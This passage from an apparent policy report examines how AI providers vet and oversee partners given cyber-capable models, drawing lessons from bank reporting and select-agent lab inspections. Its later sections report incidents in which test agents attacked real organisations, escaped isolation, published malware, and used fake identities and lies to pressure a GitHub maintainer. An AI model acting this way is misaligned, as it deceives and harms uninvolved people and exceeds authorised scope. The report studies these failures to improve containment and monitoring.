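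OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, 13 days earlier. The company had also concluded that risks often appear only over time, and a representative told Axios that looking at a single prompt and response was often not enough (*OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). But OpenAI never imposed a retention rule like Anthropic's, and it presented the system as a way to keep offering zero data retention.

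The two systems differ mainly in what the provider learns. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company receives the category and severity of each alert, without the content, and can use them to decide whether to act against an account. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to show OpenAI the conversations if it wants to appeal.

| | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
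|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | The customer's own cloud storage | The customer's own systems, or OpenAI's storage under keys that only the customer holds |
| Who can read it | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
| Who receives the full alert | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider's staff learn | Not explained in the announcement | Category and severity |
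| Stage | Public beta from November 2026 | Tests with early customers in August 2026, with wider release planned from September |

OpenAI makes one exception to its promise about content. It keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for human review, because US law requires it to report such material.

### If the customer is the wrongdoer

Both systems work well when an honest customer has a dishonest user, but less well when that user is the person who receives the alerts. At Trenchant, where Peter Williams oversaw the search for the thief, an alert about his own activity could have gone to someone who reported to him.

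Alerts work worst when the whole organization is a front for criminals. The attackers then learn from an alert which of their activities the provider can detect, and nobody who receives it wants to stop them.

OpenAI keeps a limited signal for itself, so a dishonest customer cannot simply delete the alert. This works well for most customers. If an accounting firm sets off a severe alert for offensive hacking, OpenAI hardly needs to see the content to know that something is wrong. But an approved red team would set off the same alert in its ordinary work. To tell whether anything was wrong, OpenAI would have to ask for the conversations, and according to its announcement, the customer decides whether to share them.

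Anthropic's announcement describes flags that go only to the customer. The older safeguards, which screen each request separately, still run alongside the new system and could catch a crude attempt. Anthropic also decides which organizations are eligible, so its approach relies more heavily on having admitted honest customers. Its automated systems read the content, and they could report a category and severity to its staff, as OpenAI's do, without breaking Anthropic's promise that no employee sees a conversation.

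The gap matters most in the Cyber Verification Program, because its published rules do not bar organizations in the upper tiers from using the exemption that allows zero data retention. A dishonest red team with this exemption would have a capable model, relaxed blocking, and no stored record outside its own control.

A provider could narrow the gap without going back to storing prompts for 30 days. It could require upper-tier partners to explain a severe alert within a day or two, and suspend those that refuse. It could also let an outside reviewer with suitable clearance read the flagged conversations on the partner's premises. Both measures would inconvenience honest partners, but the upper tiers have few members and the most dangerous permissions.

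### Banks and suspicious-activity reports

Banks have monitored their customers for decades and have had the same problem with volume. Software flags unusual transactions, and staff review the alerts. If the bank still has grounds for suspicion, it normally has 30 days from detecting the activity to file a suspicious-activity report with the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Financial institutions filed about 4.7 million of these reports in the 2024 fiscal year, or almost 13,000 a day.

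There is little evidence on how many suspicious-activity reports anyone uses. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, published a survey of 19 member banks. The banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 percent of the reports. If that rate held for all 19 banks, about 1 alert in 625 led to a follow-up.

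That figure probably understates how useful the reports are. Investigators can search the Treasury's database without contacting the bank, and a report that nobody reads this year may help trace a suspect later. The banks also had an interest in making the rules look wasteful. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of staff at six law-enforcement agencies. More than 72 percent said they had used reports filed under the banking-secrecy law in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Those reports include routine reports of large cash transactions, and the survey measured how many investigators use the database rather than how many reports they use. Both surveys can be accurate if investigators search often and most reports never match a search.

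Banks file so many reports partly because regulators punish them for missing a crime and seldom for filing too much. In October 2025 regulators tried to cut some of the work by confirming that banks do not have to document every decision against filing. An AI provider has nearly the opposite incentive, because each false accusation annoys a paying customer and a missed case may never be discovered.

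Some banks have kept their alert queues short by monitoring fewer transactions. TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said its automated system had not monitored 92 percent of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, over roughly six years, while managers held down the compliance budget. Anyone who judged the bank by its backlog of alerts would have missed the problem. An AI provider should therefore track what share of its traffic its monitors cover, including traffic that passes through cloud companies.

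The banking rules differ most from the new AI systems in who is told about a suspicion. A US bank must report it to the government and may not tell the customer about the report. If the suspect is a director or senior executive of the bank, the bank must inform the other directors but not the suspect. Anthropic could adapt the rule about directors and executives by having each customer name someone outside the team that uses the model to receive a copy of every alert. That would help against a manager like Williams. A front company would name an accomplice, so the alert would have to reach someone outside the company, as a bank's report does.

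## Self-certification, inspection and incident reporting

When a partner joins, it accepts conditions on matters like background checks for testers and contractors' use of unmanaged laptops. The provider can see what the partner asks its model to do, but it can't tell from those requests whether the partner still meets these conditions. For that, it needs evidence from inside the partner's organization.

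### Attestations, certificates and inspections

An attestation is the easiest evidence to obtain. It can cover any requirement, and having to sign one may lead an honest company to look into something it had neglected. But the person who signs can report only what he knows. On the form for OpenAI's cyber program, the signer declares that the information is accurate to the best of his knowledge after reasonable inquiry. A security chief could truthfully sign this without knowing that one of his testers was lending out a login. The contract, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, goes further by requiring the company to warrant that the information is correct "in all respects". This strengthens OpenAI's position after an incident but doesn't help it discover the problem sooner.

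An outside certificate means that someone other than the partner has checked at least part of the claim. Anthropic asks an in-house red team for proof of its company's security program. It accepts a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, or a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an accounting firm tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. But the audited company hires the auditor and helps decide which systems the audit covers, so the audit may not cover the red team's own machines. Anthropic also accepts the cybersecurity section of the company's annual report, which is closer to self-certification because the company writes it.

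In an inspection, an outsider chooses what to look at and can compare the paperwork with what is in the facility. Inspections are the most expensive of the three methods, but they cover only the days of the visit and what the inspector thinks to check. For more than 20 years, the US government has inspected laboratories that hold select agents, and the failures of those inspections are a good guide to what inspectors overlook.

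### How the select-agent registry works

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run the Federal Select Agent Program. A laboratory applies by listing the agents it wants, the people who will handle them, the rooms and the planned work. Inspectors visit the laboratory before it receives a certificate, which lasts for up to three years. One person at the laboratory, the responsible official, has to make sure it follows the rules.

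The laboratory also needs approval to change what it registered. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 changes that required its review, 551 of which revised the description of existing work, according to its annual report for that year. Requiring approval is a stronger control on scope creep than OpenAI's rule, which requires a partner to report material changes but not to wait for permission.

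Registered laboratories keep an inventory of their select agents. They need permission to send any to another laboratory, which must also be registered. A laboratory that leaves the program must prove it destroyed or transferred everything it held.

The program inspects each laboratory when its registration comes up for renewal and aims to visit at least once in between. The Government Accountability Office's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) explains that a visit can take one inspector a day or ten inspectors a couple of weeks, depending on the laboratory's size. In February 2017 the program decided to make all the in-between visits unannounced.

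Anyone who has a select agent, registered or not, must immediately report a theft, loss or release. A loss means the laboratory cannot account for the material. A release means the agent got past the main containment barriers or a worker was exposed to it, for example through a needlestick. The law also requires that Congress receive yearly figures, such as those in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021).

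| Federal Select Agent Program, 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered organizations at the end of the year | 230 |
| People approved for access | 8,902 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |
| New corrective action plans | 1 |
| Suspended or revoked registrations | 0 |

The 273 releases are less alarming than they sound. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of them, often because a patient's sample turned out to contain a select agent. Laboratories gave 945 people medical checks or treatment as a precaution, and nobody fell ill. Eight of the nine losses resulted from poor record-keeping, and the laboratory recovered the missing material in the ninth case.

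The absence of reported thefts is limited evidence that none occurred. Program officials told GAO that nobody had reported a theft since reporting became mandatory in 2003. But experts at a meeting GAO convened pointed out that a thief could take a little material from a vial and grow more, and the inventory would still match. Copying an exploit from a partner's disk likewise leaves the original in place.

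Inspection depends on steady funding. In 2025, the latest year with figures, the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports, 88 percent of them within its target of 30 business days. It had met the target every time in the previous three years, but a lapse in government funding limited its work for 43 days in the fall of 2025. The program also sent two laboratories urgent findings that year that needed immediate action.

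### Live anthrax from Dugway

In May 2015 a private company told the CDC that it had found live anthrax spores in a US Army shipment that should have contained only dead ones. The spores came from Dugway Proving Ground, a military site in Utah, where a laboratory killed anthrax with gamma radiation and supplied it to researchers developing defenses against biological weapons.

The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) found that Dugway had produced 86 batches of supposedly dead spores since 2004. The laboratory tested each batch, found nothing alive and issued a "death certificate". After the company's discovery, the laboratory retested the 33 batches it still had with a new method and found live spores in 17. Samples from those 17 had gone to 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. GAO counted 575 shipments, none of which caused an infection.

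The death certificate depended on Dugway's own test, which could cover only part of a batch because testing uses up the material. If a batch contains 20 live spores and the laboratory tests 5 percent of it, the chance that the tested part contains none of the 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. Even a perfect test would therefore often pass such a batch. The Army also thought that damaged spores might repair themselves later, in which case a batch could pass correctly and still contain live spores afterwards.

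A Pentagon review in July 2015 found that the staff seemed to have followed their protocols correctly but that the protocols were deficient, Inside Defense reported. The Army's report in December was more critical of the staff. It found that some employees had manipulated or carelessly produced records used to certify the batches, and that managers had played down earlier accidents, but it could not establish that any of this caused the shipments.

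Government inspectors had visited Dugway without noticing the problem. They read the procedures and examined the building but did not review how the laboratory produced the dead spores. The Army found that laboratories prepared extensively for announced inspections and tended to cut back their work with select agents during them. The visits were also two or three years apart. The program told GAO that validating a procedure was the laboratory's job, so nobody outside Dugway checked whether its method worked.

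Other military laboratories had similar gaps. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General found that the department's select-agent laboratories had used protocols that nobody had validated for the purpose, and had been inspected irregularly or not at all.

Each time a batch of anthrax was wrongly certified as dead, it also left the program's control. Dead anthrax is not a select agent, so the recipients did not have to register and had no reason to take the usual precautions. An AI partner makes a similar decision when it judges a finding safe to give to a client, because the program's security requirements do not apply to the client's computers. A provider that inspects partners should therefore examine how they make that decision and test some examples itself. In January 2017, the select-agent rules gained requirements for validating the methods laboratories use to kill pathogens.

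### The smallpox vials

Smallpox is supposed to exist in only two places, a CDC laboratory in Atlanta and one in Russia. In July 2014, employees clearing out a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory on the National Institutes of Health campus near Washington found six vials of smallpox. The vials had been in cold storage since the 1970s, according to National Geographic (2016). The CDC grew live virus from two of them.

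The relevant check was the registry. Since 2002 the law had required laboratories to declare any select agents they had, including smallpox. But these vials had been forgotten, and the scientists who stored them had left long before the law existed. Inspectors did not find them either, because they visit registered rooms and compare the vials there with the inventory. This can reveal that a listed vial is missing, but not that an unlisted one is in an unregistered storeroom.

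Finding forgotten material requires searching everywhere, including places that should be empty. The National Institutes of Health did this later in 2014 and found more undeclared select agents, including ricin and the bacterium that causes plague. Smaller finds still occur, and in 2024 the program told the FBI about two cases in which select agents were found outside registered space or were not listed in the inventory. The two agencies have proposed a separate form for reporting such finds, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*.

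A provider that hosts its model can track credentials more easily, since it issues the API keys and can list every one that still works. It has no list of the exploits and vulnerability reports that partners have saved. An old folder of findings from a finished test is probably an AI program's closest equivalent to the smallpox vials, and only the partner can search for it.

### What GAO criticized and what changed

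In a 2017 review, GAO questioned the program's independence because the CDC and APHIS both run laboratories that the program oversees. To reduce the conflict, the agencies had agreed that APHIS would lead inspections of the CDC's laboratories and that, from March 2015, the CDC would lead inspections of the Agriculture Department's laboratories. APHIS still led at least three Agriculture Department inspections after that date, which its officials said was because they had overlooked the change.

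Program officials saw advantages in the arrangement because inspectors could consult their agencies' scientists about unfamiliar techniques. In Great Britain, an independent health and safety agency oversees the laboratories instead. AI providers have a different conflict of interest, since they would be inspecting their paying customers.

GAO also reported complaints that inspectors spent their time counting vials and checking that a "Rob" in one record was the "Robert" in another, which left less time for examining whether procedures were safe. Officials replied that the program's mandate was to focus on security, and that a lock on a door is much easier to verify than safe technique at a bench. This explains why inspectors tend to check whatever is easy to measure, but the recent accidents had come from unsafe procedures.

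Reporting was also incomplete. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that nobody knew how many times laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely between 2003 and 2015.

GAO made 11 recommendations in 2017 and has since marked them all as implemented. Under a procedure from December 2017, each agency leads the inspections of the other's laboratories, and the two directors review the schedule every two weeks. An outside review in 2019 made eight more recommendations on independence. By September 2020 the program was also using two scores to decide where to inspect, one based on a laboratory's size and the agents it holds, and the other on its past violations.

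These changes are useful but limited, because the program is still part of the two agencies and the violations score depends on what earlier inspectors found. A laboratory with Dugway's problems could have scored well until the private company opened its package.

### What the rules cost researchers

In 2010 M. Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of how the select-agent laws of 2001 and 2002 had affected research. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws, their authors, and the collaborations between institutions. For comparison, they looked at researchers who studied *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the laws did not cover. To measure efficiency, they divided the number of papers by US research funding.

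The number of papers rose after 2002, but funding rose much faster. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Casman told Grant that anthrax research produced an average of 17 papers per $1 million before 2002 and 3 afterward. She estimated that the cost of research had increased about fivefold for anthrax and twofold for Ebola. Authors also left the field faster than those in the comparison group did. Other feared effects did not appear. CMU Portugal (2010), a research partnership that includes the university, reported no mass exodus of American scientists and no harm to collaboration within the country.

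The study cannot show how much of the lost efficiency came from the laws. The government greatly increased biodefense spending after the anthrax letters, around the time it tightened the rules. If funding grew tenfold and papers only doubled, papers per dollar would fall by 80 percent even without new paperwork. Some of the money may also have gone to buildings and vaccine development, which produce few papers. The study also covered only two pathogens.

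Interviews suggest that the rules caused at least part of the cost. Scientists told Casman they were diverting research money to guards and cameras, and some said their work took twice as long. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said getting clearance for the highest-security laboratory took her about a month in 1998. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months just to start training in a lower-security one.

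Berger (2018), in *Opportunity Cost Case Studies*, adds indirect costs, such as abandoned research and lost training opportunities. The number of registered organizations fell from 276 at the end of 2016 to 230 at the end of 2024. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed select agents. That may be true, but whether an organization decides it needs them depends partly on how burdensome the work has become.

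### What the AI programs check

The AI programs use a different kind of evidence for each requirement.

| Evidence | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Background checks, control of devices, limits on outbound traffic, advance permission for each test | Accuracy of the application, and the signer's authority to apply |
| Documents | Identity, testing record, proof of a security program | Government ID and business information, with more on request |
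| Software | Expiry or removal of API keys, limits on user numbers | Registered network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber, hardware keys for individuals |

Software checks provide the best evidence because they test a requirement every time somebody uses the model. On Anthropic's developer console, a partner that leaves API keys on when its tier forbids them doesn't get the special access. This is much better than an inspection every three years, but it works only for settings that the provider's own systems can detect. Partners still attest to the other conditions, which mostly concern their own people and equipment, such as whether an approved tester ever had a background check.

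Documents fall between self-certification and inspection, and they go out of date. Anthropic asks for a current ISO certificate when a red team applies, but its program description sets no deadline for submitting a new one. A partner could let the certificate lapse and keep its access.

### Audits and public incident reports

Neither Anthropic's description of its program nor OpenAI's addendum gives either company a right to audit its partners. Applicants to Anthropic's program accept further terms in the application portal, and those terms could include an audit right. OpenAI's nearest substitute is a right to demand more documents or assurances as a condition of continued access. Even Fortra, which sells a much less capable product, has the right to audit its customers once a year.

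Auditing everyone would be expensive. In the 2016 fiscal year, the two agencies had about $26.5 million to run the select-agent program for 276 registered organizations, or about $96,000 per organization. At that rate, overseeing the 2,000 organizations and workspaces in Daybreak would cost $192 million a year. Overseeing the 200 or so organizations from Project Glasswing would cost about $19 million, which a company of Anthropic's size could afford. The real costs might well be lower, since an auditor can check many computer settings remotely and doesn't have to enter a containment laboratory.

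Random audits would be cheaper still. Suppose that 10 of 200 partners have attested to controls they do not have, and that an audit always reveals this. A provider that audited 20 partners at random each year would have about a 66 percent chance of catching at least one of the 10. Each of the 10 would have a 10 percent chance of being caught that year, which may be enough to worry a company that would lose its access. The audits should be unannounced, given how laboratories prepared for the announced ones.

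Neither company commits in its document to publishing incidents. Partners must report suspected misuse to OpenAI, but the addendum does not require OpenAI to tell other partners or the public. The select-agent program publishes a yearly count of its incidents without naming the laboratories. Each provider could do the same for stolen credentials, unauthorized users and suspended partners, which would give outsiders a first estimate of how often partners leak.

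People outside the inspection system would need a way to report problems too. A customer discovered the live anthrax, and employees clearing out a storeroom found the smallpox. The select-agent program has confidential reporting channels, but they have received no more than five reports a year since 2015.

A count of incidents is useful only if partners report honestly, and OpenAI's terms discourage this because a partner that reports a stolen key may be admitting to a breach for which it owes unlimited damages. Registered laboratories reported 83 releases in 2024 and none lost its registration, so they had much less reason to hide one. OpenAI could limit the liability of partners that report a theft within a day. This would slightly weaken their incentive to guard their keys, but OpenAI could close a stolen account before the thief had much time to use it.

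## AI agents that go beyond an approved test

An AI agent can attack outsiders even when the person running it is honest and has permission for the work. The older systems had no close equivalent. A vial of anthrax stays where its owner puts it, and Cobalt Strike carries out its operator's commands. But an agent given a goal chooses many of the steps itself, and some of them may affect people who never agreed to a test. Vetting the user does little to prevent this unless somebody also checks the environment the agent runs in.

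### The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models. Developers trust it enough to let it switch off their misuse filters so that it can measure what a model could do for a determined attacker. In late July 2026, it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for practicing attacks. It ran its challenge 122 times across seven models, including 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

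The agents had to break into the simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data called a flag. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given them internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none of them tried to break out or attack AISI. This separation protected AISI but not anyone else, because the agents could still reach the internet.

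In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 in nine runs and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol in one run. Most of the 19 came from one Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public project on GitHub, a website where developers share software. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run harmful code.

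The Record reported that when a GitHub user publicly identified the malware, the agent rewrote its change history, claimed the malicious part was accidental, and arranged more fake endorsements. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect. It acknowledged that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on people being alert.

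The unauthorized activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but some of the activity had gone unnoticed for up to three days. AISI was not monitoring the tests themselves as they ran, so an agent that used only ordinary connections might well have gone undetected for longer.

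AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The mistake explains only part of the misbehavior, which also occurred in some runs where agents had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported ambiguities in how each side had expected the internet-enabled tests to run.

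In August, AISI could not yet say when the agent had understood it was dealing with real people. In its own assessment, published in October, Anthropic called the attempt to pressure the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and to notify the users the agents had contacted. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October 1 it had tightened its internet access controls, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and it was resuming most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Tests used to have internet access by default, but staff must now justify it.

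### The incidents Anthropic disclosed on July 30

Two days after AISI's alert, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, separate from AISI's. One involved Mythos 5. Anthropic had started looking for such incidents on July 23, after OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a sealed test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems. All six involved test environments from Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic evaluate its models. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

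The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack and broke into a real one with the same name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it identified the system as real in its written reasoning but continued the attack.

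Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

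The third, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as unrelated to the challenge.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, which the first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate the four incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff.

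In both sets of incidents, honest testers had given a model a hacking challenge with its cyber safeguards off. The main difference is that AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, while Anthropic and Irregular did not know that theirs was open. Anthropic first described its incidents as mainly an operational failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models, which had apparently explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

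Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21 percent of its runs at AISI, while Anthropic's first review found a break-in in about 1 run in 23,500. These rates can't be compared fairly, because the models, tasks and set-ups differed too much and AISI counted attempts as well as successes. But even at the lower rate, a partner that did 10,000 runs would have about a 35 percent chance of at least one break-in, assuming the runs were independent and each carried the same risk.

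### The WorkOS incident

WorkOS sells software that companies use to manage their customers' logins. In October 2026, an outside researcher's AI agent got into one of WorkOS's internal tools and took data. The researcher had been running cybersecurity benchmarks when the agent escaped its isolated test environment, according to the company's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026).

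The agent first got into the tool on October 25 and copied records in bulk on October 30. WorkOS discovered the intrusion later that day, after the bulk copying was over, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system. The data included business contact details, customers' account histories, and excerpts from sales calls and support conversations. A limited number of the support messages contained the email addresses of customers' own users.

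WorkOS named four causes, all in its own defenses:

- The tool was reachable from the internet when it should not have been.
- It accepted a predictable credential meant only for software development.
- It did not limit how quickly anyone could request records.
- Monitoring failed to catch the activity soon enough.

WorkOS disclosed the breach on November 2, and the researcher then came forward. An outside forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs. The researcher said the data had been deleted and never shared. WorkOS might have taken much longer to find the source if the researcher had not come forward.

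The bulletin does not say whether the researcher belonged to a vetted-access program, so the breach cannot be counted as a failure of such a program. However, an approved partner's agent could cause the same kind of breach.

| | AISI's tests | Tests with Irregular | WorkOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open on purpose | Open by mistake | The agent escaped isolation |
| First known action | July 25 | January | October 25 |
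| Discovery | July 28, by the tester's security monitoring | July and August, by Anthropic's reviews of old transcripts | October 30, by an employee of the victim |
| Effect on outsiders | Attempted deception of real people, no known lasting harm | Break-ins at real organizations | Theft of business data |

### Why the usual entry requirements do not help

AISI would pass almost any admission check because it is a real institution with a good reason to test models. Its staff were doing their jobs, and background checks and limits on the number of users would have made no difference. Phishing-resistant logins and registered network addresses keep outside attackers from using a partner's access, but in this case the legitimate user had started the agent.

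Requiring permission for each test helps only if the agent stays on the permitted target. The Opus 4.7 testers intended the model to attack a fictional company, so there was no company to ask for permission.

Attestation fails for a different reason. Anthropic and Irregular could both have signed, in good faith, a statement that the test environment had no internet access.

Clear instructions take little effort to write and probably prevent some incidents. Anthropic now asks testers to state which targets and actions are allowed, and to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". Telling a model it has no internet access when it does could lead the model to treat real systems as part of the simulation. Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution, because agents are more likely to look for another way when the intended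 one is blocked.

Instructions are a weak constraint on an agent that may reason its way around them. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance on the Australian government's cybersecurity website, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. This seems right for vetted access, because a partner gets each new model before anyone has much experience with it. Anthropic's incidents are only limited evidence that better models will make containment less important. Anthropic noted that only the newest of its three models stopped after identifying its target as real, but cautioned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Even that model had broken into a company before it stopped.

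### Isolation and outbound limits

Isolation is the best protection for tests that can run on simulated systems. Anthropic wants these tests to run in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment connected only to the model. Testers should keep the API keys outside the sandbox and verify the set-up before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for ways out, under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it finds one. Verifying the connection would probably have prevented the incidents with Irregular. The WorkOS case is a reason to look for ways out as well, since that researcher's environment was supposed to be isolated.

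A penetration-testing firm has to let its agent access clients' systems, but limiting the agent's outbound traffic to each client's addresses would stop it from reaching a similarly named company.

An agent limited to a list of approved addresses can still misuse the sites on that list. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. If it had allowed only GitHub, an agent could still have submitted malicious code there. The same is true of a software registry that accepts uploads. A partner should therefore give the agent a local copy of the tools it needs, or block it from sending anything to the sites that host them.

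### A person who can stop the run

Every approved test should have a named person with the authority and the technical means to stop it. AISI's staff could shut everything down within an hour, but for up to three days they did not know they needed to. The named person can therefore help only if live monitoring detects when an agent goes beyond the test's limits. Anthropic asks testers to have a monitor that alerts a human and ends the run when this happens. Providers already struggle to review their partners' traffic, so it makes sense for partners to monitor their own tests.

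Some safeguards have to stop agents automatically. Mythos 5's malicious package reached 15 systems in about an hour, and many companies would take longer than that to reach the right person at night. For its internal tests, Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts someone. The Australian guidance also recommends practicing emergency shutdowns and using short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke.

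A provider that hosts the model can also stop a run by cutting off the agent's access, because the agent cannot continue without its model. But this does not remove a package that other people have already installed.

### Making containment a condition of access

Anthropic has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. On August 31 it said it was developing companion practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, which also ran without cyber safeguards. The entry requirements it introduced in October address part of the problem by making partners in the two upper tiers limit outbound traffic. The Defense Access tier doesn't require this, which is easier to justify because it still blocks offensive work.

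Upper-tier partners only attest to their limits on outbound connections, but the provider could test those limits directly. Before relaxing the safeguards for a job, it could have the agent try to contact a harmless server outside the approved list. Because the provider hosts the model, it would see the result and could refuse to start the job if the connection worked. A dishonest partner could fake the result, but the test would still catch the kind of mistake that Anthropic and Irregular made.

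## What a leaking program still achieves

A vetted-access program that leaks can still be worth running. An attacker who can't simply sign up for a model has to invent a company, steal a login or pay someone who has one, and any of these can fail. If the attacker gets in, the provider may have a record of what they did and can shut them out. Meanwhile, partners are repairing flaws the attacker could have used.

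Suppose 100 criminal groups could make good use of a model, and 5 of them get into the program on its first day and stay for six months. Together they get 30 months of use. If everyone could use the same model without safeguards, the 100 groups would get 600 months. The program has leaked badly but has still prevented 95 percent of the criminal use. It has probably prevented less than 95 percent of the harm, since the groups that get in are likely to be the most skilled.

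### The case for differential access

Differential access means deciding who gets a capability, and when, so that defenders benefit more than attackers. Its proponents accept that no restriction lasts. A foreign intelligence service can steal a model or build its own, and criminals can wait for an open-weight model to catch up. If a developer refuses everybody, attackers will eventually get the capability anyway, and defenders will have lost the chance to prepare.

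The argument holds only if the restriction fits the danger and the organizations given access can keep the tool secure and have the staff to use it. A developer might, for example, promote a weak capability to everyone and give a very dangerous one to only a few organizations. It should give places first to defenders whose work protects many others, such as the makers of widely used software. A small hospital may need a finished product, money or outside specialists more than it needs access to the tool. Once open-weight models have the same capability, restriction mostly hurts defenders, and the developer should promote the capability instead.

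A program's value therefore depends on how long the head start lasts and, during that time, how much defenders repair and how much reaches attackers. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws that no other model can, and defenders repair a fixed share of the remaining flaws each month. The table shows how many flaws are still unrepaired when attackers get an equivalent model.

| Share repaired each month | Open after 3 months | Open after 6 months | Open after 12 months |
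|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 857 | 735 | 540 |
| 10% | 729 | 531 | 282 |
| 20% | 512 | 262 | 69 |

Doubling the repair rate from 5 to 10 percent helps about as much as doubling the head start from six months to a year. A provider can influence the repair rate, while the head start depends mostly on its competitors. A leak shortens the head start for anyone who gains access through it. At the 5 percent rate, a group that gains access after three months has 857 flaws to choose from, instead of 735 after six.

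A head start seems to help defenders less in biology than in software. A software company can often fix a flaw in weeks, but developing a vaccine and giving it to a population takes far longer. The case for restricting biological capabilities therefore depends more on keeping them away from attackers altogether.

### How long the head start lasted

On June 2, 2026, Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have models like Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI was already close with GPT-5.5. AISI found that this model and Mythos Preview each made one of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever measured, both in April. But both models were closed, so their developers could still control who used them.

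Open-weight models were further behind. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared them with older closed models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the 32-step attack. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of a Claude model from February. AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat April's jump.

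Z.ai's next model came close to doing so within weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards, giving access only to selected security partners. This was in effect a vetted-access program. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under a license that lets anyone use and modify them.

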